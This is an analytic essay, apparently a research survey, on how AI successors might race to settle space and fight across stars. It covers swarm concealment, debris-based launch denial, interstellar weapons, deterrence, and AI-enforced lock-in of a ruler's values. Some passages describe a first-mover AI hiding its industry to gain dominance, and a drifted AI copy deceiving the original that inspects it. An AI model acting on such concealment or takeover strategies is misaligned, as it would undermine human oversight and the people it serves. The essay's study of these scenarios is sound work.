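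The first mover would also want to hide. Its collectors could be about a millimetre thick, so telescopes on Earth would hardly see them edge-on. It could work on the far side of the Sun, or claim that the collectors powered an asteroid mine. Stone gives hiding only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long. An AI successor that feared such a project would probably not rely on telescopes on Earth, and could use its own spacecraft to look for the heat that all industry gives off. It could not rely on noticing a drop in sunlight, since a swarm that caught 0.1% of the Sun's light would reduce the sunlight reaching Earth by no more than the Sun's normal eleven-year cycle does.

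Once several swarms existed, one owner could block the others' sunlight by building closer to the Sun. Building closer also takes less material, because a full sphere at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun has only about a fifteenth of the area of one at Mercury's distance. Heat limits how close an owner can build. A flat, dark plate at a tenth of the Earth's distance would reach about 1,050 kelvin, so the owner with the most heat-resistant design could take the innermost position. Stone concludes that the Sun may end up with one owner. However, a rival that was losing its energy supply might attack before the shadow was complete.

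SpaceX made 75% of the world's space launches in 2025, according to the Bennett School's *Research compares SpaceX's dominance of orbit to the East India Company's maritime* (2026). The economist Alessio Terzi argues that each success makes it faster and cheaper than its competitors. This advantage would help a company deliver the first factory, but the long exponential growth would begin only when the factory could copy itself.

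### Blocking launches

A first mover might try to keep its rivals on the ground. Fin Moorhouse examined the crudest method, filling low orbits with debris, in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). A rocket crosses the region with the most debris in only about eight minutes, so at present about one launch in two million would end in a fatal collision. Even after a runaway chain of satellite collisions, known as Kessler syndrome, about 78% of rockets would get through on very pessimistic assumptions.

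Deliberately placed debris could be much worse. If it were dense enough to cause an average of ten fatal hits per ascent, a rocket's chance of avoiding them all would be e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000, and its owner would need some 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through. By Moorhouse's formula, reaching that density would take about 60,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized grains. (The study's text gives 6,000, apparently because of an error converting kilograms to tonnes.) At roughly $1,000 per kilogram, launching the grains would cost $60 billion today and perhaps a fiftieth of that in fifteen years.

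Shields would make the grains much less effective. At several kilometres a second, a grain shatters when it hits even thin foil, and a second wall can then absorb the fragments. Shields of this kind have protected the International Space Station for more than two decades. If shields stopped nine hits out of ten, the rocket in the example would take an average of one fatal hit instead of ten, and 37% of launches would succeed. Moorhouse also assumed that every grain had the most harmful size, and thinks the tonnage needed might really be 10 to 1,000 times larger. Small grains fall out of orbit, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them.

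Rivals would also notice hundreds of launches carrying sand, and launch sites are easy to bomb. A power strong enough to hold off everyone else until it had launched all the sand could probably take over the Earth directly. Debris launched from a base on the Moon would be harder to stop at its source, but getting it into low orbit would take either braking vehicles or three to six months of repeated passes through the upper atmosphere. In *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse concludes that debris is a much smaller threat to the long-term future than it first seemed, and suspects that there are better ways to block launches.

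A reader's comment there suggests blocking launches with a grid of satellites armed with lasers and interceptors. Rockets are fragile while they climb, and weapons fired from the ground have to overcome gravity and the atmosphere. But the grid has to cover the whole planet, while the other side can launch everything from one place at once. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, only about 4% of the satellites are above the horizon at any launch site, so a grid of 1,000 would have about 40 in position to attack a massed launch. The grid's owner could attack launch sites between launches, but that would be open war on Earth.

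### Would rivals wait?

Readers of Stone's post objected that nobody would be given a long head start. Machines that can build an industry in space can also build one on Earth, so any successor that has them will start growing immediately. With monthly doubling, a successor that waited a year would fall twelve doublings behind, as much as the world economy grows in about 280 years at 3% a year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, likewise holds that competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth.

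Stone replies that a successor falling behind on Earth might put all its resources into space expansion while the leaders were busy with each other. It might already own asteroid mines, or be willing to spend an amount its rivals thought absurd. This is the most plausible way a successor could control Earth without controlling the solar system, but it works only if the leaders overlook the race into space, the one contest that could make them lose their lead.

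Another objection is that growth on Earth might produce a winner before anyone needed the Sun. By Binder's figures, growing from present energy use to solar panels on all the land would take a little over eight doublings, which is less than nine months if output doubles monthly and more than eight years if it doubles yearly. A successor three months ahead of its rival might win on Earth with monthly doubling, but with yearly doubling its lead would be so small that the two would probably enter space nearly equal. The faster the growth, the stronger the case for Stone's 70% over the 30%.

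None of this industry exists yet. Spacecraft have returned only grams of asteroid material to Earth, and nobody has refined metal or made a solar cell from it in space. One reader argued that developing the industry would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could run in secret. This objection is strong for the next few years, but weaker for AI successors that had already automated research and factories on Earth.

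### Earth against a rival in space

If one successor left Earth and the other stayed, the one that stayed could lose even if it had been stronger at the start. This is a particular danger for AIs that defend human institutions. An army or a company may have no mandate to settle space, and its leaders may not want to. An AI without such limits could use the resources there to attack the Earth, perhaps by steering an asteroid towards it or building a laser with a beam wider than the planet. A swarm of solar collectors that caught about 1.4 billionths of the Sun's output could double the energy reaching the Earth if a third of the collected sunlight ended up in the beam. To be safe, a defender would need enough resources to beat any weapon a rival could build from what the defender had left untouched.

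The usual reply is that Earth could strike while its rival was still small. A swarm that starts with one square kilometre of collectors needs about 21 doublings to match the power of an Earth covered in solar panels. Earth would therefore have more power for about 14 years if the swarm doubled every eight months, but for only about 21 months if it doubled every month.

Weapons that reach low orbits already exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains that a missile able to carry a weapon 2,000 kilometres can usually lift it about 1,000 kilometres straight up. But Mercury and the asteroid belt are tens or hundreds of millions of kilometres away. A flight to Mars takes about seven months. In that time, an industry that doubled every eight months would not quite double, but one that doubled every month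 would grow 128-fold, and the weapons sent against it might be far too few when they arrived.

An attacker could easily damage a collector but would struggle to destroy enough of them to matter. At Mercury's orbital speed, a one-gram pellet carries as much energy as a quarter of a kilogram of TNT, but it might only make a hole in a thin sheet. Smith points out that a swarm keeps working at almost full capacity after losing a few collectors. The mines and factories that make the collectors are better targets, and at first there would be only a handful.

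Collisions between its own collectors could also destroy a finished swarm. If the collectors drifted onto random orbits, they would hit each other at very high speed, and the fragments would smash more of them. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that a full swarm would destroy itself this way within about a year, and *Dust to Dust* (2026) compares this to the chain of collisions that threatens satellites around the Earth. The owner has to steer its collectors constantly, so an enemy that broke into the steering software could wreck the swarm without firing at it. But collisions are rarer in a sparser swarm, and one that caught 0.1% of the Sun's light could drift for centuries before most of its collectors were hit. An intruder could therefore destroy the swarm quickly only when it was nearly complete, years after its owner had gained the power to burn the Earth.

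## The physics of war between stars and galaxies

Powers that settled different stars might not stay equal, since one could grow faster or prepare for war sooner. If a strong power could take its neighbours' stars by force, who settled them first would matter little, and one power might absorb the rest, as Qin absorbed the other Chinese states. If defenders could hold their stars, each star would stay with its first settlers, and the winner on Earth would keep the galaxy only by reaching the stars before anyone else. Whether that winner would control the galaxy permanently therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage over distances of light years.

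In November 2025 Beren Millidge analysed this balance for a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years apart. He assumed that a single civilisation in each galaxy used the energy of all its stars and had invented every possible technology, and that nothing could travel faster than light. He concluded that a prepared defender would have a strong advantage. Rob Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presented the analysis in a 2026 video. Both men consider three weapons: lasers, projectiles travelling close to the speed of light, and invasion fleets. Some of their figures need correcting, and the important corrections favour the defender.

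### Lasers

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. Millidge imagined stars across the attacker's galaxy powering a combined beam of 10<sup>35</sup> watts, about the output of 260 million Suns. Overcoming Earth's gravity to blow the planet apart takes about 2.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, so the beam would need about 2 milliseconds if all its power hit the planet. Millidge gave 10 microseconds and Wiblin "a few microseconds". Both times are too short, but the error makes no practical difference because nobody could react within 2 milliseconds either.

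Focusing the beam is a more serious problem. Light from a mirror spreads as it travels, to a spot of radius

r = 1.22 λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror. With a wavelength of 1 micrometre and a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, the spot at Andromeda's distance has a radius of about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> metres, a fifth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The Earth would catch about one part in 20 million of the beam. At 10<sup>35</sup> watts this is still enough energy to boil away the oceans in about a second, but blowing the planet apart would take half a day. The output of a single star, sent the same way, would give the Earth about 100 times its normal sunlight.

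To concentrate the beam on an Earth-sized target, the mirror would have to be about 4.5 million kilometres wide, more than three times the width of the Sun. Millidge calculated that telescopes would have to span about 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to make out a one-kilometre feature in Andromeda. The same law limits how tightly a beam can be focused, so a 300-kilometre spot would need mirrors spanning about a third of the Earth's distance from the Sun. That is far more than the thousands of kilometres that Millidge thought would be enough to hit targets a few hundred kilometres across. Small telescopes scattered over a wide area can combine their images, but scattered lasers waste most of their power. If the mirrors fill a thousandth of the area, only about a thousandth of the power reaches the central spot.

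The attacker also has to aim using old information. Astronomers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after such a delay, but an artificial habitat in space that changed its speed by 1 kilometre a second could by then be anywhere within 17 light years of its expected position. If the attacker tried to burn the Milky Way's whole disc instead, the 10<sup>35</sup>-watt beam would need about 13 billion years to vaporise steel a metre thick everywhere, and 130 million years for even a centimetre. Lasers could therefore ruin whatever stayed near a star, or near the black hole at the galaxy's centre, but not a civilisation that kept moving.

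### Projectiles

A solid projectile could carry sensors, survey the defender's galaxy during its last tens of thousands of years of flight and steer into a moving habitat. At 0.9 times the speed of light (0.9c), each kilogram has about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules of kinetic energy, equal to 28 megatons of TNT, so the projectile needs no explosives. Millidge's *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) describes a 50-tonne craft for settling other galaxies at this speed, and a weapon could have the same mass. Launching a 50-tonne weapon would take at least 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> joules, which the Sun emits in 15 microseconds.

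A projectile launched from Andromeda at 0.9c would take about 2.78 million years to arrive. Light from the launch would take 2.5 million, giving about 280,000 years of warning. (Millidge and Wiblin give 250,000.) At that speed, the warning in years is a ninth of the distance in light years. At 0.99c, the warning from Andromeda would fall to about 25,000 years, but the launch would take nearly five times as much energy.

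The defender has this much time only if it notices the launch, which might be hard to distinguish from the attacker's ordinary industry. Millidge would therefore place sensors far outside the defender's galaxy. A sensor one light year away would still give 41 days of warning, while one on the outskirts of the solar system, at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, would give only an hour and a half.

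Defenders only have to blind a projectile or push it off course, not stop it, which is why Wiblin describes projectiles as "cheap to deflect, expensive to launch". A projectile one light year from an Earth-sized target will miss if it gains only about 0.2 metres a second of sideways speed. If its engines could change its velocity by 10 kilometres a second to steer back, the defender would have to push harder, but the light striking it would still need to carry only about a 40,000th of the launch energy.

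But that light has to hit the projectile. At one light year, the beam from a 1,000-kilometre mirror is 23 kilometres wide, and nearly all of it would miss an object a few metres across. At one light hour, the beam is less than 3 metres wide, and a station that close to the projectile could vaporise it with less than a ten-billionth of the launch energy. The vapour would keep going at 0.9c, but if the projectile were vaporised a light year from the planet, the cloud would spread so widely that less than a millionth of it would hit the planet.

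Deflection is therefore easy only for a defender with laser stations near every possible approach. It would take some 300 million stations to surround a star at a distance of one light year, with every point on that sphere within about a light hour of a station. If their mirrors weighed a kilogram per square metre, the mirrors' total mass would be about a quarter that of Ceres, the largest asteroid. A long-established power could build that many stations, but a new settlement could not.

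Dust is a cruder defence. At 0.9c, a gram of dust hits with the energy of 28,000 tonnes of TNT, and *Preliminary Notes* treats a collision with a gram-sized clump as catastrophic. A gram for every square metre of an Earth-sized disc comes to about 130 million tonnes, the mass of an asteroid half a kilometre wide. The defender would have to know the direction of the attack and put the dust far enough out for the wreckage to spread. An attacker could send something ahead to clear the path, as Millidge suggests for peaceful craft crossing dusty parts of the galaxy.

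To get past the defender's lasers, an attacker's projectiles could stay cold and dark, then break up near the target into thousands of fragments that swerve at random. Millidge's attacker also times the projectiles to arrive together with its own laser beams. They would have to leave 280,000 years before those lasers fire, so a defender that saw the launch would have that long to scatter before the first beam arrived.

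### Invasion fleets

Destroying a galaxy's industry does not give the attacker the use of its stars. For that, something has to arrive and stop, and it has to bring its own brakes because nobody at the destination will help it slow down. A rocket that arrives at speed v and brakes with exhaust of speed u must have a starting mass, for each tonne that comes to rest, of

((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c))<sup>c/2u</sup> tonnes.

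| Arrival speed | Exhaust at 4% of light speed | Exhaust at 10% of light speed | Exhaust of pure light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 12 tonnes | 2.7 tonnes | 1.1 tonnes |
| 0.5c | 920,000 tonnes | 240 tonnes | 1.7 tonnes |
| 0.9c | 10<sup>16</sup> tonnes | 2.5 million tonnes | 4.4 tonnes |

Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne ship, which carries a 30-gram payload, has roughly the mass ratio shown for a ship travelling at half the speed of light with exhaust at 4% of light speed. Wiblin's estimate that slowing down takes basically as much equipment again as speeding up is far too low for an invader arriving at 90% of light speed, even with a perfect engine. Because a projectile does not brake, it can put 2.5 million times as much mass on target for the same launch energy as an invader with exhaust at 10% of light speed.

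An invader could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas around the galaxy. But each tonne arriving at 0.9c has to lose 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules. Spread over a thousand years, that is 3.7 billion watts, the output of several large power stations. If the invader braked with a rocket instead, the exhaust would point straight at the defenders. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge comparing the braking fleet to a gigantic beacon.

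The beacon argument is weaker against a small invader. One tonne braking a light year away looks as faint as a million-tonne fleet braking a thousand light years away, and one self-copying machine might be enough for an invasion. Millidge expects invaders to be small probes that arrive after bombardment has destroyed parts of the defender's sensor network. They would multiply in the damaged areas and then build lasers. Because these lasers would fire from inside the galaxy, they could be aimed using information hundreds or thousands of years old, rather than millions.

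### A defender without fixed targets

Millidge writes that an ideal defender would keep nothing that an enemy could aim at from afar, so attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog." It would lift hydrogen out of its stars and distribute it to billions of habitats, which would burn it in fusion reactors and keep changing their orbits. It would also hide idle factories in the cold and dark, scatter copies of its minds and keep weapons for a second strike.

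Dispersal would take time, though. Removing 1% of the Sun's mass would take the Sun's entire energy output for about 300,000 years. Taking apart a planet like Jupiter would need only about 170 years of that output, and Jupiter contains enough hydrogen for a great many habitats. A power that had just covered its star with collectors would still be vulnerable for centuries.

Dispersal would also slow thinking across the whole system, because signals take years to travel between stars but only about 3 microseconds to cross a computer one kilometre wide. The fastest minds would therefore be the most concentrated targets. An AI successor might lose more from dispersal than a human society would, since fast thinking could be its main advantage.

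Satellites are a small present-day example of safety in numbers. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit towards defence. Losing one of these satellites to a missile does little harm, whereas losing a single large satellite may blind its owner.

### Between neighbouring stars

Most stars in the galaxy's disc are a few light years from their nearest neighbours, hundreds of thousands of times closer than Andromeda. The table shows how this affects an attack with 1,000-kilometre mirrors. The last column gives the energy an attacker would need to be sure of destroying one habitat that could change its speed by 1 kilometre a second, assuming that destroying it means vaporising steel a metre thick.

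| Distance in light years | Age of information when a beam lands | Warning of a projectile at 0.9c | Width of the laser spot | Energy needed, in years of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 years | 5 months | 90 km | 1 |
| 100 | 200 years | 11 years | 2,300 km | 600 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 years | 110 years | 23,000 km | 60,000 |
| 2.5 million | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 58 million km | 400 billion |

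The region where the habitat could be and the laser spot both widen in proportion to distance, so the attacker needs about 30 trillion shots at any range. But a wider spot takes more energy per shot. Dodging therefore protects a habitat very well against an attacker in another galaxy, fairly well against one at a star 1,000 light years away and poorly against one at a neighboring star.

A Dyson swarm cannot dodge, because it has to stay around its star. If its collectors weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, vaporising a full swarm at Mercury's distance takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, which the Sun emits in an hour. An attacker with its own swarm that turned a third of its starlight into laser light could do this in about three hours of firing, spread over six weeks while the collectors on the far side orbited into view. The victim would have no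 warning before the first collectors burned.

Stone nevertheless estimates that defence has a fivefold advantage in a war between two stars with swarms, and thinks it could plausibly be as high as twentyfold. Stone gives several reasons. A cloud of debris around the star would absorb the start of an attack and warn the defender in time to move its collectors or throw dust in the way. The defender has its energy and materials at hand. Repairs probably take less energy than attacks across light years. An attacker 100 light years away would not learn whether it had succeeded until a century after its beam landed. To gain the star, the attacker would also have to defeat any ships the defender had kept outside the system.

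The debris cloud could not block a beam for long. One carrying a star's full output could vaporise rock with about half the mass of the Earth in a day. The cloud could still be a very effective alarm, because collectors are thin and would catch very little of the beam if they turned edge-on in response.

Distance matters again because repairs take time. If a square kilometre of collectors survived and the swarm doubled every eight months, it would be fully rebuilt in 37 years. An attacker 100 light years away could not see the surviving collectors and hit them before then. But an attacker four light years away could land a second shot eight years after the first, when the survivors had doubled only twelve times. Firing for a few hours every eight years would prevent the victim from rebuilding the swarm for as long as the attacker liked.

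The victim could do the same to the attacker if some of its lasers survived, so two neighbouring stars would have the same problem as two nuclear powers on Earth. Each could wreck the other's industry almost without warning, and peace would depend on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Stone's figure is a judgement about defenders that keep a debris cloud and a constant watch, and Stone warns that a star without them could be lost to a laser with no warning. Millidge also thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched at this range, with only a small advantage for a well-prepared defender.

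Stone thinks that attackers would have the advantage in wars over human populations, because they could kill people by spreading radiation over a large area, without aiming precisely. Machines that don't need living bodies would be harder to kill, so AI successors might be able to hold stars that people could not.

### The first years of a settlement

A new settlement has almost no industry. Stone expects that building a basic swarm would take about twenty years, and that until then any fight would be between spacecraft, in which attackers have the advantage. The first settlers might arrive only a few years before a rival's ship, which is too little time to prepare defences.

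With Stone's fivefold advantage, a settlement could hold out against the full power of a similar star once it had a fifth of a full swarm. If it started with one square kilometre of collectors and doubled them every eight months, it would reach that size in about 35 years. A twentyfold advantage would shorten that by only 16 months, so the speed of growth matters much more than the exact size of the advantage.

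Distance would protect the settlement for much of this period. A rival d light years away would not see the settlers arrive until d years later, and its laser beam would take another d years to reach them. If the settlement is vulnerable for 35 years, only rivals within about 17 light years can burn it in time, and only those within 12 can reach it with ships travelling at half the speed of light. If the settlement doubled every month, it would be safe after four and a half years, less time than light takes to travel to the nearest star and back. The main danger would then be another ship that arrived at about the same time. Millidge likewise expects short wars early in a galaxy's history, in places that rival settlers reached almost together.

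*Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) simulates rivals fighting over planets in a galaxy of 200 habitable worlds. The side with the larger product of fighting effectiveness and the square of its numbers wins each battle. A force of 2,000 beats 3,000 opponents if each of its members is three times as effective, and it has 1,000 survivors. An invading party with a tenth of the defenders' numbers must be more than 100 times as effective to win, which favours whoever has had time to multiply.

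Even the largest civilisations in the simulation left wide gaps where small ones survived. These gaps remained because the large civilisations' planets ran out of colonisation attempts or had no suitable neighbours, not because the small civilisations defended themselves well. AI successors that could live on asteroids and keep sending probes would probably fill such gaps, so the result is weak evidence that small powers would last.

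### The Dark Forest

If stars are easy to burn and hard to defend, settlers may have reason to attack anyone they find. According to the Dark Forest argument, named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, a civilisation that detects another should strike at once because it cannot tell across light years whether the other is peaceful. A weak neighbour may also become dangerous before the next message arrives, and it may be reasoning in the same way. If the argument is right, the galaxy's silence would be a sign that everyone is hiding.

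Wiblin contrasts the Dark Forest with the peaceful universe that he and Millidge expect. If no attack could destroy a prepared defender, being seen would not be fatal and striking first would achieve little. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, however, imagine a civilisation that lives on ships travelling so close to the speed of light that a year on board lasts 10,000 years outside, which would let people cross the galaxy in a lifetime. At that speed, a one-gram grain hits with more energy than 200 megatons of TNT, and enemies could arise during what seemed to the travellers a short time. Reiss and Feng think this combination gives the Dark Forest strong support. Their argument does not apply to settlers who have stopped.

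The oldest detailed reply uses deterrence. In *MAD with aliens?* (2013), Korhonen asked whether a rational civilisation would destroy another merely because it might become a threat. Korhonen takes the danger seriously, because a one-tonne object at three quarters of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to 11 gigatons of TNT, more than the 6.5 gigatons Korhonen gives for the world's nuclear arsenal. With a telescope like Hubble, astronomers might notice a large probe approaching at 0.12c only 12 to 24 hours before it hit.

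But to escape punishment, an attacker has to find every important target, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anyone else who sees the attack. If it is 95% sure of each of these four things, its chance of suffering a counterattack is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19%. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance is 34%. Its information about its targets would also be old. Korhonen calculates that if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so the information would be at least 400 years out of date by the time an attack landed.

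Even a few survivors would be dangerous in the long run. Korhonen estimates that 5,000 people growing at 1% a year could reach 7 billion in little more than 700 years. That would actually take about 1,400 years, and growth would have to be 2% a year to do it in 700. Surviving machines could recover in decades. A powerful civilisation could also set up a decoy that looked weak to draw out aggressors.

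Korhonen also thinks deterrence between stars would avoid one of its main dangers on Earth. When weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, nobody has to keep forces on hair-trigger alert, and a victim has time to work out who attacked it. But the victim has to survive the first attack. A laser could destroy a whole swarm in weeks, so only forces hidden away from the star could wait before responding.

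Part of the argument weakens when the rivals are AI successors from Earth. They might settle stars only a few light years apart, so their information would be years old rather than centuries old. Korhonen also assumes that an attacker fears for its home planet, and suggests that the threat of losing 1% to 10% of everything is enough to deter it. A power with 10,000 stars would lose only 0.01% if retaliation destroyed one, so a victim would have to threaten at least 100 stars. Bostrom's imagined AI, which is indifferent to risk, would be harder to deter. Leaving aside the energy spent on the attack, if it had an 81% chance of gaining a star unpunished and a 19% chance of suffering retaliation, it would attack unless it expected the retaliation to destroy more than about four of its stars.

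Dam's more recent paper, *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), also deals with Korhonen's unseen witnesses. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first, ten of which assumed a known list of players, and asked what happens when nobody can be sure the list is complete.

In one of Dam's examples, a civilisation has found a neighbour that is certain to attack it. The civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving each period if nobody attacks. The neighbour's attacks succeed 99% of the time, and the civilisation's own strikes succeed 90% of the time. Over three periods, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking gains it 0.722 of a period. But an unseen third party might attack those who strike and protect those who do not, which could leave the striker with up to 0.9 of a period less than if it had done nothing. Striking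 is sure to be the better choice only if the chance that some unseen party acts is below 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 45%. With 200 later periods, the limit falls to 4%.

This result rules out a general case for striking first that rests only on facts about the neighbour. It does not show that restraint is safer, since unseen parties might equally reward aggression, and Dam proves the same kind of limit for cooperation. In one of Dam's cases, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, whose attack makes a strong enemy look elsewhere, so the striker lasts longer. The result also does not apply to a civilisation that knows every other choice would destroy it.

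For successors from Earth, the result makes the early years the most dangerous. If each successor had watched every launch from the solar system, it might put the chance of an unseen party at a few per cent, and the usual argument for striking a dangerous neighbour would still hold. After a million years of settlement, nobody could be so confident that no unseen party existed. Dam describes two papers co-written by Karim Jebari that differ on a similar point. The earlier one finds that two civilisations that cannot communicate may go to war out of mutual fear. The later one argues that finding one neighbour suggests there are many more, and that something has kept them all from attacking.

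### Why strong defence would fix the borders

Wars can be fought for profit as well as out of fear, and strong defence removes the profit. If an attacker must spend five units of energy to overcome each unit of defence, and the defender owns 100 units, counting everything it will ever be able to use, then a defender willing to spend all 100 would force the attacker to spend more than 500 and capture nothing of value. A defender that would spend only 10 could lose, because the attacker would spend 50 and gain the other 90. Conquest stops being profitable when the defender is willing to spend about 17 units, a sixth of what it owns. If the attacker had to spend 20 units to overcome each unit of defence, about 5 would be enough.

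This holds for an attacker of any size. Under Stone's ratio, a power with six stars could defeat a power with one, but it would end with less than it started with if the smaller power resisted to the end. The smaller power's safety would then depend on whether the larger one believed it would resist, and such a threat is hard to make credible. A machine that had bound itself to resist would have an advantage over one that might give in.

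Wiblin gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips, which would get more of them by converting its own galaxy and staying there than by invading the next one. A power that hated its neighbour, or wanted to stop something the neighbour was doing, might still attack even if it used more resources than it gained. Wiblin adds that bargaining or trade would probably get it what it wanted with fewer resources. These calculations leave out weapons such as vacuum decay, which could destroy attacker and defender alike.

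The same factors that discourage war would also make the first division of the stars permanent. Wiblin expects a land grab lasting a few million years, after which each galaxy would belong to whoever got there first. A late arrival could not take settled territory, even with a larger army. A power that had no rivals when it left Earth could therefore hold what it settled against any that appeared later. But a rival whose ship reached a star first could hold that star too, and so could a colony that stopped obeying its founder.

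## Whether the first winner's control would last

Suppose one AI successor wins on Earth and sends out the first ships with no rival in flight. History suggests that its rule would still end, because rulers die, their heirs want different things, subjects rebel, and new weapons or foreign armies overthrow governments. But *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AI could escape all these causes of change.

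*What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's strict definition, under which a singleton has locked in its values if they never change. The 2022 paper uses a looser definition, under which a feature of the world is locked in if far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for it, so a division of the stars among several powers could also be locked in.

### How a ruler could stop change

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes a scheme for keeping control. The winner writes a constitution, as complex as it likes, and trains an AI to enforce it. That AI commands machine soldiers and police designed to obey the constitution, and watches for anyone building machines that don't. The winner stores copies of the AI's weights in many places. Working versions will learn and change, so the winner regularly loads the unchanged original to inspect them. MacAskill compares this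 to being able to ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Storing an AI exactly is the easy part of making control last. Suppose the winner keeps 51 copies of an AI of 10<sup>15</sup> bits and compares them once a year, and that each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping between comparisons, which is far worse than real storage. If the majority decides each bit, the chance that even one bit goes wrong in a billion years is about 2 in 100 trillion. This assumes that errors strike the copies independently, so the method would fail if an intruder altered most of the copies at once.

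The inspections are harder. The original can judge only what it is shown, and after a million years it would be judging systems with far more experience than it has. A version whose goals had drifted would have a reason to deceive it. The scheme therefore needs a reliable way to read an AI's goals directly from its weights, which nobody has yet.

MacAskill adds that an ageless ruler could design its subjects to approve of the regime, which would then need little surveillance. New technology would also stop disrupting the established order once a society had discovered nearly everything it could, a condition he calls technological maturity.

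A winner would not need all this at the start. A government with a 95% chance of surviving each decade has only a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. But it could use its first 10 years to secure the next 20, those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Only 27 such steps cover a billion years. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of completing them all is 25%. If the risk of failure starts at 5% and halves with each step, the chance is 90%.

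Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, was less sure. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. He called his treatment of it hand-wavy and could cite only informal notes by Riedel.

### Governing across 100,000 light years

The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and the Sun lies roughly 27,000 light years from its centre. If Earth sent a question to the far edge, the answer would arrive about 150,000 years later. No central ruler could approve decisions at that distance, but each ship could carry copies of the constitution and the original AI, along with the machines that enforce the constitution.

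A reader of Overcoming Bias asked why a governor 25 light years away, whose replacement would take generations to arrive, should obey anyone. A copy of the ruler would obey because it wants the same things. But Hanson's worry applies even to copies. He argues on the same blog that a single lasting failure can undo every other success, and that the danger grows with the number of colonies and the distance between them.

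Suppose each settled star has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of breaking away for good. With 100 billion settled stars, about 100 would break away each year at first. The winner would lose only 0.1% of the galaxy in a million years, but 63% in a billion. To limit the loss to 0.1% over a billion years, it would have to cut each star's yearly chance of breaking away to one in a trillion.

Loyal neighbours might retake a star, since a power enforcing its rule does not need to recover the resources it spends on the conquest. If a defender can hold off five times its strength, as Jordan Stone guesses, one rebel star could resist five equal neighbours but not six. A rebellion that spread through 100 stars before anyone noticed could resist 500 loyal ones. The neighbours would also have to be close enough to respond quickly. A neighbour four light years away could hit the rebels with a laser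 eight years after the revolt began, while a fleet sent from 1,000 light years away at half the speed of light would arrive 3,000 years after it began.

Copies can also diverge without any of them breaking the rules. Two faithful copies 1,000 light years apart will see different events and may reach different conclusions from the same constitution. News of one copy's decision would take at least 1,000 years to reach the other, which may have been acting on its own conclusions in the meantime. Keeping the copies more alike also carries a risk, because a single hostile message could exploit a flaw they all share and subvert the copies at every star that received it.

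### Selection at the frontier

In Hanson's 1998 model of settlement, whoever spreads fastest ends up owning the frontier. Hanson says this result requires that colonists' values vary or be able to change, that colonies be free to act on those values, and that the waves of settlement start far enough apart for the fastest lineages to pull ahead. Exact copies that police each other would lack the variety and the freedom.

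However, enforcement could itself be a handicap, because a lineage that skipped the inspections would save time and materials. If it left 1% more descendants in each generation, it would be only about 10% more numerous than its obedient rival after ten generations. After 10,000 generations, the calculated ratio would be 10<sup>43</sup> to 1, which in practice means that the rival would have disappeared from the frontier.

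The strength of selection therefore depends on how far each ship travels. Crossing the galaxy in hops of ten light years would take 10,000 generations, whereas a ship sent directly from the Sun takes one. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues against Hanson that long-range launches involve few generations and use limited resources, so competition within a civilisation might lead to different behaviour.

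A power that has covered its star with collectors (a Dyson swarm) would probably have enough energy to send a ship directly to every star in the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne ships would need 10<sup>21</sup> joules each, so sending one to each of 100 billion stars would take about three days of the Sun's output. MacAskill suggests that minutes or hours would be enough for smaller craft. The winner could thus claim the whole galaxy with one generation of ships, before selection had time to change its descendants.

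A competitor that started at about the same time could take most of the galaxy by spreading slightly faster. On his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman (2012) imagines two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the stars with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. If they start ten light years apart, the Locusts spread 1% faster, and each star goes to whoever arrives first, the Eudaimonians keep only the stars within a region about 500 light years in radius, a ten-thousandth of the galaxy's disc. If the Locusts were faster by only one part in 100,000, an almost straight border would divide the galaxy.

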